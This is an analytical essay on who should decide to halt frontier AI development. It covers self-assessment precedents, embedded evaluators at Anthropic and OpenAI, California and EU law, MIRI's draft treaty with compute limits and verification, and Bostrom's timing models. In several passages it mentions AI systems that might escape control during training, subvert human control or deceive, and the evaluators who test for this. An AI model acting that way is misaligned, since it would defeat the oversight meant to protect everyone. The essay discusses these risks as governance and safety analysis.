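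Food companies have had even more freedom. Under a 2016 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, a manufacturer may decide for itself that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and sell it without telling the agency. Some manufacturers notify the agency anyway, and Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 of these voluntary notifications for a 2013 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The manufacturer's own employees had made 22.4 percent of the safety assessments, employees of a consulting firm it had hired had made 13.3 percent, and expert panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants had made the remaining 64.3 percent. In March 2025, the US health secretary told the FDA to look into ending the option to sell such ingredients without notifying the agency.

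CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reviewed a danger much more like the one that worries MIRI. Some people feared that its Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole or an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Five physicists, most of them CERN staff, reported in 2008 that there was no danger. They wrote that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already repeated the collider's whole program about 100,000 times. A committee of outside scientists who advise CERN endorsed the report. Opponents went to court in Hawaii and Strasbourg, but neither court stopped the collider.

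Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the collider to show why such reassurance needs checking, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety argument can itself be mistaken, so the chance of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound)·P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed)·P(flawed).

Suppose the argument puts the risk at 1 in a billion, 1 in 1,000 such arguments has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the risk, a thousand times the reported figure. For very small risks, the quality of the assessors therefore matters more than the number they report. Boeing's assessment is a good example.

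These cases narrow the claim about self-assessment but do not help the AI companies much. Boeing, the food manufacturers and CERN all went ahead because they had concluded the danger was negligible. None reported a 10 or 25 percent chance of catastrophe and continued on its own authority. The FAA also grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and the FDA can take an ingredient off the market. CERN is the most difficult precedent for MIRI, because it judged an alleged threat to the whole planet and no outside safety regulator had to approve the collider.

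If the narrower claim counts against Amodei because he gave a high risk estimate, it doesn't count against a rival who builds the same system and reports no danger. A legislator who relied only on such admissions would give executives a good reason to stop making them. Soares's panel would avoid this problem because it would assess both companies regardless of what their leaders said.

### Does any normal standard apply?

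One commenter objected to the whole comparison in the replies to Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay urging people to state their fears about AI plainly. Another reader had called the situation unacceptable "by any normal standards of risk management". The commenter, who had been arguing from the viewpoint of someone with a 25 percent estimate, replied that, for the future of humanity, "there is no normal standard of risk management". The commenter thought invoking one was as silly as it would have been for Britain or the United States to do so when debating whether to join the Second World War. Despite rejecting this argument, the commenter also wished that people would simply not build such systems.

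The objection has some force, because ordinary limits become impossible to meet when they are extended to all of humanity. Britain has a limit for the risk of an accident that kills 50 people. If that limit shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, as safety engineers often assume, it would be about 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion people. That is far below the natural risk of extinction that humans have always lived with, so no policy could meet it. A government deciding about AI also has to compare dangers on both sides, as it does in war. The same commenter feared that a badly designed campaign to stop AI could make matters worse, and cited the Iranian leftists who helped bring down the Shah.

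The war analogy helps the companies much less, however, because governments, not arms manufacturers, decide whether to go to war. Even if no risk figure from aviation or nuclear power fits the decision, it doesn't follow that a company should make it.

Physicists on the American atomic bomb project faced a comparable decision in 1942, when they worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, the project leader Arthur Compton told her he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Other participants remembered the calculations differently, and the threshold may partly come from Buck's retelling. But if she reported it correctly, a 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times the limit Compton set in the middle of a world war.

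### A regulator like the one for medicines

Drug approval is the usual model for taking such decisions away from companies. The manufacturer runs and pays for the trials, but the FDA decides whether they are good enough, and the drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus proposed a similar safety review for AI before wide release, and Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems.

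Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that FDA-style approval fits AI poorly if applied simply. A drug is a fixed substance, while a model changes with each round of training and each tool connected to it. Drug trials measure known kinds of harm, but nobody can list in advance what a highly capable AI system might do. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether, and they expect better testing to remove some of the difficulties.

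Approval before sale could also come too late for the danger that worries MIRI. It is early enough for a drug, which harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse, but an AI system that could escape control might do so during training or while the company was using it internally. The closer analogy is the permission a drug company needs before first giving a new substance to people, which for AI would mean a permit to train.

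In his MIRI response, Soares considered a similar scheme, in which companies would have to show in detail that they understood how a model works before building a larger one. He decided it was mostly not worth pursuing, because a regulator would struggle to run it and it might get in the way of a complete halt. He and the critics of a drug-style regulator therefore agree that officials could not reliably judge the evidence, but they draw opposite conclusions. Soares takes the difficulty as a reason to allow nothing. A critic can answer that drug regulators also began with crude tests and learned to use better ones by regulating.

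### Who assesses AI companies in 2026

AI companies still do most of their own risk assessments, although they now let outsiders see much more. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Later that month, the heads of the largest companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord as voluntary, with four layers of oversight that include internal and external audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

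Anthropic began carrying out its promise in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares this arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions are justified.

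This improves on the written policies of 2023, but it falls short of Soares's panel because Anthropic chose METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges concludes that METR is not, largely because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. The comparison with banking fails because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiner's agency.

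METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and found that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. A British parliamentary committee asked for the parts of the report that Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 in White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the details could help competitors. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair replied the same day in Byrne (2026), a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He wrote that her reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

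Anthropic has also hired help from Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. It concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors:

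- Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that it may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well the company's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
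- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. For example, under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and thinks the assessors are credible, but compares Goodfire's part to contract work.

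Government testing also depends partly on the companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many leading models before release, but Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September.

### What the law requires, and who can stop a project

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They must also disclose how much they use outside evaluators,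 but the act does not require them to use any. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not let the state refuse permission for a model because the risk is too high.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Companies that offer the most capable general models in Europe must test them, assess and reduce risks to society at large, and report serious incidents. The company still makes the first assessment, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use these powers to remove a dangerous model from the European market, but they are much less suited to stopping an American company from training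 one in the United States and using it only in its own research.

In the United States, the decision to stop training therefore rests mainly with the companies. METR, Apollo Research and the other assessors can publish a warning, but no agency has to act on it. A British member of parliament asked in November whether ministers had discussed proposals to let the US government temporarily halt advanced AI development on safety grounds. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentioned regular talks with the US government about AI but did not say whether these proposals had come up.

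## From the admissions to an international halt

MIRI wants governments to make the decision to stop instead of leaving it to the companies, and its proposals have become more detailed since 2023. In March of that year, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model and to lower the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data center, he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

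MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took a more moderate position with the US Senate that December. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he asked for a federal office with the power to license frontier AI, and for a registry recording where advanced AI chips are, who owns them and what they are for. He also wanted the United States to lead a coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that did not join.

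MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 goes further than licensing and makes China a founding partner. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite Amodei's estimate among others and write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They add that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, so the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until somebody does. Their case for a halt over stricter regulation depends on this claim about alignment, which they acknowledge they do not fully defend.

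### How the agreement would work

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and which other powers might join later. A technical body under the council would run inspections and adjust the limits. Its head could tighten them in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Another limit covers clusters of AI chips, measured against Nvidia's H100.

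| Activity | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training a model | 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | 16 H100s or the equivalent, about $500,000 in 2025 | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

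Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lowest training threshold and two years to reach the highest, so the ban would be hard to break on hardware that inspectors don't watch. It would also restrict new models to less computation than earlier frontier models used. GPT-4, in 2023, took more than ten times the maximum the ban would permit. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

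Limits on computing power would not be enough, because better methods have cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

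Verification would start with chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find its large chip clusters and place them under monitoring. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because a handful of companies dominate production. Inside data centers, they could use cameras, power measurements and slow network connections, which allow chips to run a finished model but make it hard to train a new one. Research is harder to check. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organizations, and asylum for whistleblowers. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers.

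A country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agreed. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites, and could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies. The agreement would also let any member act on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. That member should normally try sanctions and similar measures first, but could then sabotage or bomb the facilities responsible, and the council would review the attack afterward. Against a small country, this might work much like existing efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but between the two founders, the United States and China, enforcement would ultimately depend on one nuclear power's willingness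 to attack another.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving problems successfully for years, experts agree that their methods work, and a globally monitored project can proceed carefully. They think meeting these conditions could take decades. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence.

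MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same thresholds. When Scher and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings that July, they still called the proposal technically sufficient "if implemented today". That claim is harder to defend now than in 2025, when they judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence just by running. METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research casts doubt on that judgment. If existing models can do much of the research, a halt must also control what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive monitoring.

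### Putting the danger to officials

No government will negotiate such an agreement unless its leaders take the danger seriously. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says that people who work on AI policy make this less likely by hiding what they think. He recommends asking dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers do not. One of his examples of courageous speech is an executive admitting that nobody should be allowed to race toward superintelligence, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person.

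Soares's main anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak frankly, but even the boldest suggested only that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he or she was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought the process could start within three years.

Some officials already treat the companies' warnings as evidence. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects their statements, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres's remark that the alarm bells over AI are "loudest from the developers who designed it". Most of the American politicians quoted there want to understand AI better or make it safer, which falls well short of a halt.

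Soares applied his advice to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, though it would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He told friends who were drafting it to name the threat of extinction and write rules strong enough to prevent it. One of them later concluded that this advice had been wrong, because the bill had failed by being slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson from the objections of Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who talked about competition with China and about rules that protect large firms. He thought they had taken the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry, since annual reports would be far too weak a response to companies that were about to kill everyone.

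Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, disagreed in the comments. He thought a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and he could not see who would have switched to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill surely would not have. He thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, aimed narrowly at preventing extinction, rather than the same one with more restrictions. He recalled saying at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted that hindsight might have distorted his memory.

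Shlegeris has the stronger argument about passing the bill, and Soares largely concedes the point in his own recollection. California's later transparency law required less of companies and passed, but it cannot stop a dangerous project, which is Soares's complaint about such bills. It is much harder to tell whether a bill about extinction would have improved the debate even though it was bound to fail. Soares's best evidence is the reception of his book with Yudkowsky. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. But none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately were yet willing to do so in public.

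### From a high risk to a halt

Amodei's 25 percent does not separate the risk with a halt from the risk without one, and an official choosing a halt also needs to know what waiting would cost. Suppose that a halt would cut the chance of everyone dying from 25 to 10 percent. Among 8 billion people, this would save

(0.25 − 0.10) × 8 billion = 1.2 billion expected lives.

The drawback of a halt is that people would go on dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year and 1.24 billion over twenty years. A twenty-year halt would therefore lose as many lives as it saved only if safe superintelligence would have prevented every death during that time. If it would have prevented half of them, the halt could last nearly forty years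 before the lives lost equalled the lives saved.

The example favors the companies by assuming that superintelligence is available now and that its cures would reach everyone at once. It also counts the cures as certain, although on these figures an immediate launch has a one in four chance of killing everybody. And it overlooks the people who would die before a later launch and so wouldn't benefit from its lower risk. Correcting these last two problems moves the break-even point only to about 21 years.

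The example also favors MIRI, because it assumes that Amodei's catastrophe would kill everyone and that the halt would work. The 10 percent figure is invented. If twenty years of research lowered the risk only to 20 percent, the halt would save 400 million expected lives, about as many people as die worldwide in six and a half years.

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives a longer average life than never building it whenever

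(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent, still above Amodei's estimate.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also models a halt that eventually ends. The table gives some of the paper's optimal waiting times, assuming that people value each year of life 3 percent less for every year they have to wait for it.

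| Yearly reduction in risk from safety research | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | 93 years |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |

If the risk is within Amodei's range, the best choice in Bostrom's model is a short wait or none. Waiting for decades is best only if the risk starts much higher and research is slow, which is roughly what MIRI believes. On Bostrom's assumptions, the executives' estimates could justify a pause, but not the halt MIRI proposes, which would require MIRI's own estimates.

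Those assumptions favor faster AI development. If people live 40 more years on average at a constant death rate, that rate is 2.5 percent a year, about three times the actual rate. At 2.5 percent, the halt in the worked example would break even after about seven years instead of twenty. More important, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. He notes that his earlier work, which also counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

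Averages can also hide who is harmed. Near the 97 percent limit, a launch would probably kill almost everyone in exchange for a small chance that the survivors would live for centuries, and few people would consent to that. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves imply any particular policy, and adds that old and sick people have more reason than others to want an early launch. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, writing at 58, interprets Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring a rush and calls that position abhorrent.

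Bostrom and MIRI also disagree about when to stop. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study, so he generally favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that once one exists, governments must control its use as well as prevent new training. Bostrom's pause would come too late if, as they argue, the first such system could escape control, but an earlier halt would give up the period when he expects safety research to be most productive.

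### Would a rival continue?

Soares's essay quotes Vance making the most common political objection. Asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. MIRI accepts much of this objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the halt they propose depends on both countries taking part.

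MIRI has collected statements by Chinese officials and scholars to show that China might agree to a halt. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to discuss robust rules through the United Nations. A July version of the memo adds a warning about existential risks from the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The web version quotes Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as saying that there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

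These statements are good evidence that China would join talks but much weaker evidence that it would agree to a halt, since Yao and Yi Zeng do not set policy. Ding offered talks among all countries under the UN, whereas MIRI's agreement would give control to two of them.

MIRI's more fundamental reply is that cheating brings no advantage, because nobody wins a race to build something that kills everyone. This argument works for a government that shares MIRI's view of alignment. But a government persuaded by Amodei's 25 percent risk estimate has also heard him give a 75 percent chance that things go really well, and it may expect the benefits to go mainly to whoever builds the technology first. The admissions could therefore make a government want a halt but still leave it tempted to break one.

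This is partly why MIRI wants force available as a last resort. In their book, Soares and Yudkowsky accept that countries may have to destroy a data center if its owners will not stop. The book's online supplement includes a version of the draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which they acknowledge that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it more effective, and that written conditions make it harder to abuse. But a government that doubts the danger could see a strike on its data centers as an ordinary act of war, whatever treaty the attacker had signed.

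### How a halt could do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Developers might move to less cautious countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, where the public would see less of it. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterward. Enforcing the pause might also require a system of control that pushes the world toward totalitarianism.

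The draft addresses some of these better than others. It covers military data centers, though with lighter inspection for sensitive sites. It limits research and allows a cap on chip production, so less unused capacity should build up. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because the people who controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, could hold power permanently.

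They say less about another danger on Bostrom's list, a pause that never ends. The United States and China would both have to consent to loosening the agreement. The authors see this as protection against short-term pressure, but it would also let either country prolong the halt after most experts thought it safe to proceed.

### The autumn of 2026

Some of the newest admissions came from inside Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. His estimate is more useful to a legislator than Amodei's because it specifies both the event and the period.

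It also matches the view that Soares called a slightly weaker version of his own, and he still wanted a halt. The 14-day delay Amodei offered and the pact Altman hinted at would both let the companies decide when to stop, and both fall far short of a halt that could last decades.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its agreement all at once, and suggests they start with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state. September's voluntary White House accord fell short of even that first step, because it was between the US government and AI companies.
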